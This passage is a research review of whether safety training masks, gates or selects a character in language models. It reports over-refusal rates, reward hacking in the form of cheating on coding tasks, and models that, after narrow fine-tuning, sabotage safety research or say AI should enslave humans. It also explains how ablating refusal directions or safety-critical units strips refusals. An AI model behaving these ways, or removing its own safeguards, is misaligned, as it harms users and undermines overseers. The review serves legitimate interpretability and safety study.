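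That may be right, but some of the drift could also come from the search method. If many sets of neurons can produce refusals, a search that starts from one set may end at a slightly different one even when the model hasn't changed. Repeating the chain of searches on an unchanged model would show how much of the drift comes from the method, but Yu and colleagues don't report doing this. They also don't report whether ordinary safety training changes the selected neurons more than others. That comparison would test more directly whether training builds on the circuit they found.

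### Training only inside the mask

If refusal depends on a small part of the base model, safety training should work well when it changes only that part. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing sparse updates to the selected rows with sparse updates to the same number of random rows and with an ordinary LoRA update of the whole network. In each cell below, the first number is the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench and the second is the over-refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts.

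| Model and method | Before training | Whole network | Random rows | Selected rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 50.3% / 0.8% | 17.0% / 18.8% | 18.9% / 2.8% | 5.7% / 1.6% |
| Llama, DPO | 50.3% / 0.8% | 17.0% / 2.8% | 6.9% / 3.6% | 0.6% / 3.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 34.0% / 5.2% | 0.6% / 28.4% | 20.8% / 5.6% | 6.9% / 6.8% |
| Qwen, DPO | 34.0% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 34.8% | 0.0% / 8.0% | 0.0% / 17.6% |
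| Mistral Instruct, SFT | 39.6% / 0.8% | 0.6% / 7.6% | 9.4% / 5.2% | 2.5% / 5.6% |
| Mistral Instruct, DPO | 39.6% / 0.8% | 16.4% / 4.8% | 37.7% / 2.0% | 7.5% / 5.6% |

The choice of rows affects how often the model gives harmful answers. Averaged over four training runs, Llama gave harmful answers to 5.5% of the HarmBench prompts after training on the selected rows and to 20.3% after training on random rows. The averages were 11.3% and 19.8% for Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% for Mistral. In a larger comparison on Llama, the worst run with selected rows (8.8%) beat the best of 18 runs with random rows (11.3%). No score on the three tests of general ability fell by more than 1.5 points.

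Changing random rows also worked surprisingly well. With DPO on Llama, it beat training the whole network by ten points. On Qwen, DPO eliminated harmful answers on HarmBench whichever rows it changed, and the model refused less than half as many safe prompts when the rows were random as when they were selected. Some of the benefit therefore comes from changing few rows, regardless of which ones.

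Over-refusal was low after SFT on the selected rows partly because the model had learned to recognise fewer harmful requests. Yu and colleagues tested Llama separately on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which resemble the safe ones. It gave harmful answers to 64.5% of them before training, 50.5% after SFT on the whole network, and 62.0% after SFT on the selected rows, even though training on those rows had almost eliminated harmful answers on HarmBench. DPO on the selected rows lowered the rate to 48.5%.

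The mask in this experiment only determines which neurons training can change, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the base model contained a safe subnetwork. The masks also differed from the earlier ones in two of the three models. In Qwen, training changed 3,594 neurons, while the earlier ablation had switched off 9,972.

Neither SafeEvo nor SafeSeek reports a mask over a frozen base model that makes the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones while keeping its other abilities.

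### Subnetworks for personalities

Masks for personality come closer to that standard, because the masked model has to answer questions as a particular character. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, built such masks without gradient descent. They ran a small set of texts in one character's style through the model and recorded the average size of every input to each layer. They then scored each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of its input, and for each output the mask keeps the highest-scoring weights.

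In the unit with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, suppose one character's texts produce inputs of average size 0.1, 1 and 1. The scores are then 0.2, 1 and 0.5, so a mask that can keep only one weight keeps the −1. If another character's texts produce inputs that all have average size 1, the mask keeps the 2 instead. In the main personality tests, the masks switched off 60% of the weights in each layer. For opposite characters, Ye and colleagues also used a contrastive version. It scores weights by how differently the two characters' texts activate them, and assigns the highest-scoring weights to only one of the characters.

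They compared these masks with a prompt that describes the character and with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The scores show how often the model picked the answer that fits a given behaviour. The mask column gives the better of the two contrastive versions.

| Behaviour and model | Prompt | Mask | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power, Llama-2-13B | 41.0% | 56.5% | 64.0% |
| Seeking wealth, Llama-2-13B | 44.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
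| Identifying hallucinations, Llama-2-13B | 58.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Seeking power, Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 60.5% | 69.5% |
| Seeking wealth, Llama-3-8B | 47.5% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Identifying hallucinations, Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% |

Masks beat prompts in every comparison and trailed fine-tuning by 1.5 to 9 points. On Qwen2.5-14B, they beat prompts by similar margins. Selecting among pretrained weights can therefore produce much of what fine-tuning teaches here, although changing their values still adds something. But guessing between the two possible answers to each question would score about 50%, and the masks for power-seeking scored not far above that. Base models also follow instructions poorly, which may have put the prompts at a disadvantage. The comparison includes no random masks, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on choosing the right weights.

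The masks also separated similar characters poorly. Ye and colleagues tried to switch the model between Myers–Briggs types, a popular but scientifically weak way of sorting personalities, and their best method succeeded in 75% of cases. Some neighbouring types were almost indistinguishable inside the model, and the masks for opposite traits, such as introversion and extraversion, differed in only about 1% of their entries. These subnetworks are more like slightly different versions of one large subnetwork than separate parts. The contrastive masks overlap less, but mainly because the method forces them to differ.

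A small difference can still matter. Ye and colleagues applied the mask for one personality type to Llama-3-8B, then restored the missing weights one matrix at a time. Restoring one early MLP matrix reversed the model's result on one of the four Myers–Briggs dimensions, from 15 against 4 to 6 against 13. Restoring an attention matrix usually changed very little.

None of these characters is defined by refusing harmful requests, so the results bear on safety only by analogy. However, Ye and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-13B, and their best mask for seeking wealth scored 66.0% on the base model and 70.5% on the tuned one. Instruction tuning seems to have left the weights for such characters usable, because masks for them worked slightly better afterwards. If tuning had selected one character's weights and made the others unusable, those masks should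 have worked worse.

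## The case that safety training adds a gate in front of unchanged abilities

According to the gate view, safety training adds a small component that turns some answers into refusals and leaves the abilities behind them intact, whereas a mask would take something away from the base model. Experiments on small models, whose abilities researchers built in deliberately, show that fine-tuning can work this way. There is good evidence that larger models keep their old abilities and that their refusals depend on a fairly simple internal signal. It is much less clear that the new component is small or separate from the rest of the model.

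### Wrappers in small models

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning a large model destroyed an ability or only hid it, because nobody knows exactly what the model could do before. In 2023, Jain and colleagues therefore studied small transformers with known abilities. They built some with Tracr, which translates a short program into transformer weights, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. Fine-tuning then taught it to count only the letter b.

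In some fine-tuning runs, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could find the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one. In this shortcut, the old ability f is counting a's and the wrapper g is adding one. Models that had hardly ever counted b's in pretraining used the shortcut and did badly on strings without that pattern.

Two tests showed that these models could still count a's. When Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the models went back to counting a's and got worse at counting b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could also predict the number of a's from intermediate layers. The probe worked best after fine-tuning with a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) 100 times lower than in pretraining. With a rate only 10 times lower, it was less accurate in the models that had barely been trained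 to count b's.

Retraining gave a more mixed result. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with a wrapper needed about 3,000, not far below the 4,500 needed by a control that had learned only to count b's. In the faster group, fine-tuning had amplified an ability that already suited the new task, which is closer to selection than to a gate. The same training method can therefore produce either, depending on what the model learned in pretraining.

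Jain and colleagues also trained models to write short children's stories, then fine-tuned them in six ways to stop including plot twists. Most of these attempts worked poorly, but two reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also scored 12%, so the remaining cases were probably mostly errors by the classifier that looked for twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the two models reached 44% and 56%, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps they reached 81% and 69%, compared with 44% for the control, so fine-tuning had evidently left much of the ability in place.

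### A change that acts mainly on unsafe inputs

None of those tasks required a model to treat safe and unsafe inputs differently, but the tasks in the 2024 study by Jain and colleagues did. Each input combined a task, such as replacing every symbol with another, with a text from an artificial grammar. Some kinds of text made most tasks unsafe and others made few unsafe, so the model had to consider both parts to tell whether an input was safe. Safety training taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token, which stood for a refusal. Jain and colleagues compared three methods: SFT, DPO, and unlearning, which trains on the preferred answer while making the unwanted one less probable.

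After safety training, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed two clusters, especially in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them further than SFT did. The unsafe cluster became long and thin, with one direction accounting for about 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

To find the cause, Jain and colleagues subtracted the old MLP weights from the new ones and studied the difference, ΔW. It had almost no effect on safe inputs and a much larger one on unsafe inputs, so it behaved like the gate's switch s(x). Its outputs also lay mostly in directions that the old matrix could not produce. This alone is weak evidence, because the first matrix of an MLP has more outputs than inputs and so cannot reach many output directions, and a random change would fall largely in those directions too. However, the change from safety training lay in them more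 than the change from ordinary instruction fine-tuning did.

They then added ΔW to the old weights in different amounts. This mainly changed the behaviour on unsafe inputs. Adding more than the full ΔW from SFT made the model harder to trick without hurting its performance on safe inputs. When disguised unsafe inputs tricked a model, their activations resembled those of safe inputs and ΔW barely changed those activations, as one would expect if a gate had failed to detect the inputs.

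Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and weight changes when they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. This is weaker evidence about safety, because the chat versions also differ from the base models in everything else that chat training taught them.

### One direction for refusal

The best-known evidence for a gate in full-sized models comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a refusal direction in each. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests but changed their other abilities little. Adding activation along it made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The models clearly already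 had the abilities needed to answer, and the signal along this direction controlled whether they used them.

Refusal does not depend entirely on this direction, though. With Llama-2's standard system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to fewer than a quarter of requests even when this direction was removed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. To explain this, the paper proposes that a shared core of internal features produces refusal and other features shape its style.

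Kissane and colleagues found that refusal directions already controlled refusal in two base models, so finding one in a chat model also does not show that safety training created it.

### Recognising harm is separate from refusing

A gate needs a detector and a link from the detector to the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, published in 2025, looked for the detector at the last token of the user's instruction and for the link at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that tell a chat model to begin its answer. When the models answered harmful instructions they should have refused, the activations at the first position resembled those of other harmful instructions, but the activations at the second resembled those of harmless instructions that the model had answered. The models therefore seemed to detect the harm without refusing.

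A further experiment tested this causally. The model received a harmless instruction followed by a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, although the same push made the model refuse when it received the instruction without the question.

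Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the experiment with partial success. The harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it reversed none in a stricter version on Llama-3.1-8B that used a random direction as a control. The separation between the two directions seems to be common. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B the directions differ most in the late layers.

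Models can also detect the same topic but respond to it differently. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) describes how four models respond to topics that are politically sensitive in China. Probes recognised the sensitive topics with 94 to 99% accuracy in every model, but Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) calls the step from detection to response "routing", and treats it as a function that the network performs, not as a separate module.

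Frank traced this step in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using political censorship and refusals of harmful requests. In each model, a single attention head in a middle layer seemed to start the process, and later heads strengthened the signal. Disabling the first head weakened 10 of the 14 later heads tested. But Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 test prompts without that head, and it still refused 18 of them after Frank intervened on 26 heads in several layers, so refusal doesn't depend on any single component. The arrangement also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three models and found that training on written reasoning about safety produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models.

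If safety training only adds a gate in front of existing abilities, removing the refusal signal should leave those abilities intact. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on moral judgment. In Olmo 3, removing the signal cut refusals from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments fell only from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Refusal and moral judgment seem to share mechanisms in Llama, so the gate description fits that model less well.

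### A choice between fulfilling and refusing

Li and Kim (2026) argue in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that a model that can carry out a harmful request must already have the necessary knowledge and reasoning. In their view, safety training therefore only needs to teach the model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, along with a few standard ways to refuse. They treat the choice as a simple yes-or-no classification and expect a small part of the network to be enough for it.

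Li and Kim first compared a model's activations on a harmful request with its activations on the same request followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant answer. In safety-trained models, the activations on the request alone were closer to those on the version with a refusal. In models trained only to follow instructions, they were closer to those on the compliant version. Li and Kim say this result is necessary for their hypothesis but does not prove it. The preference for refusal also appeared in the earliest layers, which is hard to reconcile with a gate at one place in the model.

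They then grouped the network's units (MLP neurons and the corresponding channels in attention layers) by how much each unit's activation varied across safety prompts and across general prompts. They checked the groups by removing them.

| Type of unit | What it contributes to | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Safety only | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Utility-critical | General abilities only | 13.3% | 6.8% |
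| Complex | Both | 70.6% | 85.2% |
| Redundant | Neither | 14.8% | 6.6% |

In Llama-3, removing the safety-critical units raised the success rate of attacks from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered average accuracy on general tasks from 61.2% to 57.6%. This is consistent with safety training adding a gate, but also with it selecting a refusal subnetwork inherited from pretraining. Li and Kim say that safety relies on these units but does not consist only of them. The complex units, which make up most of the network, supply the general knowledge that both safety and other tasks need.

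Li and Kim compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version and report that 68% of all units changed during alignment from utility units to complex ones, which serve both utility and safety. Much of that shift comes from the definitions. They assumed that the base model had no safety function and sorted its units only into useful and redundant ones, so none could count as complex before alignment. Their finding that nearly all of the safety-critical units had previously served general abilities is more informative. If the classification is right, training built the gate mostly from units the model was already using.

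A network can learn new behaviour while most of its weights stay frozen. Li and Kim trained only the 20% of units in the original Llama-7B that seemed redundant and compared the result with training the whole model. The partly trained model scored higher on a conversation test (3.5 against 2.8 out of 10) and on school mathematics (13.4% against 8.8%), but lower on a broad test of knowledge (33.7% against 37.8%). However, this experiment taught the model to follow instructions, not to refuse.

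### DPO and the toxic neurons

Research on toxic language shows in more detail how localised such a change is. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They first identified MLP neurons that make insults and swear words more probable, then applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. DPO lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it hardly changed these neurons' weights. Throughout the network, the old and new weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles.

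The toxic neurons had become less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the residual stream away from the patterns that activate them. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO preserves the model's ability to produce toxic text and trains the model to bypass it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the improvement those neurons explain. In each original model, they set the activations of only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This reproduced at most 24% of DPO's effect. They then did the same for four much larger groups of neurons, defined by whether a neuron pushes the output towards or away from toxic language and whether its activation is positive or negative. Each group included all the neurons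 of that type whose contribution to toxicity had fallen during DPO.

| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons | Share from the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The four groups explain far more, but they are not a compact explanation because together they contain 52 to 58% of all MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues chose these neurons because they had moved in the right direction. The effect exceeds 100% in two models, probably because they left out the neurons that had moved the other way.

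The toxic neurons kept nearly the same weights in all four models, as the gate view requires. However, slight shifts in activation across the whole network kept them quiet, rather than a small component. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in DPO may cause this, because the localised wrappers of 2023 came from training without one. That is a conjecture, and the penalty limits changes in the model's outputs, not directly in its weights. Training against toxicity also did little to encourage a gate, because the non-toxic continuation was better for every prompt and the models did not have to tell two kinds of prompt apart.

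### Why a gate is not a subnetwork

In a simple example, a layer takes a topic signal t and a harm signal h, and outputs an answer signal and a refusal signal. Before safety training, the answer signal is 2t and the refusal signal is always 0. Safety training adds one weight, which makes the refusal signal 3h. Later layers produce a refusal if this signal is strong.

| Request | Outputs before training | Outputs after training | Outputs if a mask removes the old weight |
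|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (t = 1, h = 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Harmful (t = 1, h = 1) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 |

The layer still uses the old weight to compute the answer signal for both requests, even when the model refuses. Without the new weight, it would work exactly as before. A mask over the old layer can only keep the answer signal for both requests or remove it for both, because that layer has a single non-zero weight.

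Jain and colleagues found essentially this pattern in 2024. In their study, safety training added outputs in directions that the old matrix could not reach. This doesn't quite rule out a mask, because a mask can also bring new directions within reach. For example, a matrix with one input and two weights of 1 always gives two equal outputs, but with the first weight turned off, it gives 0 and the input. Real matrices contain very few zeros, so a mask has far more weights to turn off than in this example. Only a search for a mask with the same effect could settle the question.

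### When the two descriptions coincide

Both descriptions would be true if the base model already contained the whole gate and a mask only had to remove what blocks it, as with the earlier three-weight unit whose two flag connections cancelled out. The resulting subnetwork would be nearly the entire base model. A mask that keeps less than 1% of the MLP neurons, like those of Yu and colleagues, could at most identify the gate.

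The detector seems to come at least partly from pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson followed Olmo 3 through 25 stages of training, and at every stage a probe could separate moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy. Three directions that represent moral content had nearly reached their final form by the end of pretraining. SFT rotated them by about 40 degrees, and the later stages left them there.

The link to refusal looks newer. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. This similarity is weak but more than chance would explain, since comparable random directions rarely exceeded 0.07. It did not grow over the last part of pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built most of the gate.

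But Olmo's base model already refused selectively in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so some link must exist before safety training. Both findings can be right if safety training builds a second route to refusal instead of strengthening the first. Cosine similarity also shows only whether two signals point the same way, not whether they affect later layers the same way.

Llama-3-8B seems to fall between selection and addition. Yu and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.60 between its refusal neurons before and after early safety training, so much of the old circuit seems to stay in use while new neurons join it. They suggest such changes may be one reason safety training can weaken other abilities, which would not happen if it only added a gate.

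In the counting experiments, the amount of relevant practice in pretraining determined whether fine-tuning amplified an existing ability or wrapped a different one. Researchers could test this for safety training in a similar way, by pretraining models on text with different amounts of refusal, giving them all the same safety training, and checking whether it strengthens the old route to refusal or builds a new one.

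## The case that safety training selects a character, not a set of weights

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers and describes many kinds of people, so a base model can continue a text as a doctor, a troll or a film villain would. On the character view, safety training makes a helpful, careful assistant the model's default character. Unlike the mask and gate views, which are about parts of the network, the character view is about what the model writes and how training on some prompts changes its answers to others. It could be true whichever weights produce that behavior.

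### How far reweighting can go

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the second sum is the KL divergence written out. The best solution, as Rafailov and colleagues show, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

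J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best solution is π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base probabilities as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence that updates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum for rewards based on human preferences and those from automatic checks, such as whether a math answer is correct.

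The update can be very large. Suppose a base model gives a certain answer with probability one in a million, and this answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0.

| β | Factor by which the odds of the answer rise | Probability of the answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The jump is steep because making the answer nearly certain incurs a penalty of about β · log(1,000,000), or 13.8β. That is 1.38 at β = 0.1, which is more than the reward, but only 0.69 at β = 0.05. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general condition: a rare answer overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's base probability to the rare one's. A small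 change in β or in the reward can therefore produce what looks like a sudden change in behaviour.

Someone who drew 10,000 answers from this base model would have about a 1% chance of seeing the rewarded one even once. After training to the optimum at β = 0.05, the model would almost always give it. Selection among outputs can therefore yield behaviour that nobody had seen from the base model. Only answers with a base probability of zero are out of reach, and a transformer gives every answer a probability above zero. Li and Liu therefore use a practical limit, the "accessible support", which is the set of behaviours a model can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and training. They say that training elicits a capability when it stays within that set and creates one when it enlarges the set.

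The weights appear nowhere in the derivation. One can sample from π* without any training by drawing answers from the base model, keeping every answer with reward 1, and keeping each answer with reward 0 with probability 1 in 485 million. The answers that remain follow π* exactly, though getting each one takes about a million draws. Korbak and colleagues point out more generally that filtering a model's outputs and fine-tuning it can have the same target distribution. So even if an aligned model's outputs matched π* perfectly, we could not tell from the match whether training had masked weights, added a gate or reorganised the network.

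### Why training may not reach the optimum

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers that the model itself produces. An answer with a probability of one in a million would probably never come up during training, so it would never be rewarded. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, showed this by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which began with a probability of about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but Clay and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the starting probability directly. Models first trained to produce the quotation learned it quickly, while models first trained to avoid it did not learn it at all.

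Partial credit can overcome this problem. Clay and colleagues explain that when answers earn more reward the closer they come to the target, training can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that if only the final outcome earns a reward, any method may in the worst case need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) adds that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, can lose the base model's coverage of good answers during training and then converge exponentially slowly.

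Refusal is much easier to reinforce than an answer the base model gives one time in a million, since the base models that Kissane and colleagues tested already refused about half of the harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward, but Li and Liu show that it also fits the reweighting formula if the "reward" is defined from how much more likely an answer is in the training examples than under the base model. Almost any change in outputs can be written as a reweighting, so this fit is not evidence for the character view.

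### The persona selection model

The formula treats each prompt separately and does not predict behavior on prompts outside the training data, but the character view does. *The Persona Selection Model*, a post by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, is the fullest statement of this view, which they credit to earlier writers. They hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant.

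They describe this refinement as an update on evidence. Each training example pairs a prompt with a response, and characters who would plausibly give that response become more likely while others become less likely. This still leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the conversation can shift which one the model writes as. They recommend predicting the model's behavior in a new situation by asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

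Reward training does more than choose among fixed characters, which is why the word "refines" matters. Suppose a base model writes as a careful character 30% of the time and as a permissive one 70% of the time, and that they refuse a harmful request with probabilities of 90% and 5%. If training changed only how often each character appears, the model could never refuse more than 90% of the time. With one extra unit of reward for refusing and β at 0.25, at the optimum the careful character appears 85% of the time, but the permissive character's refusal rate also rises to 74%, so the model refuses 96% of the time overall. A reward for single answers therefore also changes what each character says. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* makes the related point that raters judge individual responses for qualities such as helpfulness, and their choices need not add up to one coherent character.

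Some of the evidence is behaviour that no developer would have wanted to train. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, writes of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and one Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, although this seems to make its play worse. When researchers began an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal of dangerous AI systems in fiction. Marks and colleagues argue that such behaviour comes from characters in the pretraining text. The paperclip example is weaker evidence, because the opening words strongly prompted a familiar plot.

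Evidence from inside the network bears more directly on selection. Features that researchers identify in a base model usually still work after training. Features for traits such as sarcasm or secrecy are active when people in the pretraining text show those traits, and they also produce the traits in the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations that runs from assistant-like characters to very different ones. The same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. They caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate reuse.

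### Emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence that training selects a character comes from training that goes wrong. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They published a fuller account in *Nature* the following January, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without any comment on its flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, asserting, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the later GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training.

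The control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for a class. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what each example implies about its author. Unrequested vulnerabilities suggest someone malicious, subversive or sarcastic, while requested ones only suggest someone who follows instructions. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to their post, reports the same pattern in Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the instructions had asked it to cheat.

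This explanation came after the discovery, and it could have fit a different result. Careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so the character view could also have explained models that merely became sloppy. It would have had more difficulty explaining the opposite result in another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe. A model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Old bird names are connected to the number of states only through the kind of person who would use them.

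Two further comparisons are evidence against the simpler explanation that the narrow training merely broke a safety gate. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Refusal and general character can therefore change separately. This fits the idea that a character is behind the malicious answers, but it suggests that refusal depends partly on something else, because a character who wants to enslave humanity has little reason to refuse a harmful request.

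Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model too. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers more often than its instruction-tuned version did, while training on secure code had no comparable effect. So the malicious pattern can appear without safety training. The rates are uncertain, though. The base model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a web application, where insecure code and a malicious answer can be hard to tell apart.

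Other results are harder to explain as the selection of a character. Misalignment was stronger when a question resembled the training data in format, for instance when it asked for an answer in Python. Marks and colleagues can accommodate this, because on their account the context affects which Assistant appears, but a character who is malicious mainly in Python is a limited one. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* presents a more serious difficulty. It describes a model that became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed every sequence containing a number with known sinister associations, such as 666. A reader could not tell from the remaining numbers what sort of character would write them, so either they carry traces of a character that people cannot see or the trait passed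 on by another route.

### Features for villains and sarcasm

If narrow training selects a character, something inside the model should represent that character before the training begins. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a representation in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining text. This separate network broke the activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in misaligned versions of the model, strengthened or weakened each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

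The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in their study from every aligned one. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns such characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens them because they make those answers more probable.

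Wang and colleagues also ruled out loss of safety training as the cause. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse was not broadly misaligned before training on incorrect advice, but afterward it was misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, using only a score that rewarded incorrect answers. Since a score conveys far less information than written examples, they take this to suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The written reasoning of some reasoning models trained this way included a name for their new character, in one case a "bad boy" persona.

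The change was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced them to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had apparently restored the model's general character without removing its habit of writing insecure code.

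The autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, so it could describe the change only in terms of things already present in pretraining and could easily have missed anything new. The experiments that strengthened and weakened features partly address this problem, since they show that the inherited features have real effects. But the ten features produced different kinds of bad behaviour, and no misaligned model matched any one of them, so "a character" may be a loose name for a mixture of traits.

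*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering misaligned models the other way returned them almost to normal. The fine-tuning had also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to the most influential features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training can help predict how aligned its answers to those questions will be afterwards. This suggests the starting model partly determines how the training will generalise.

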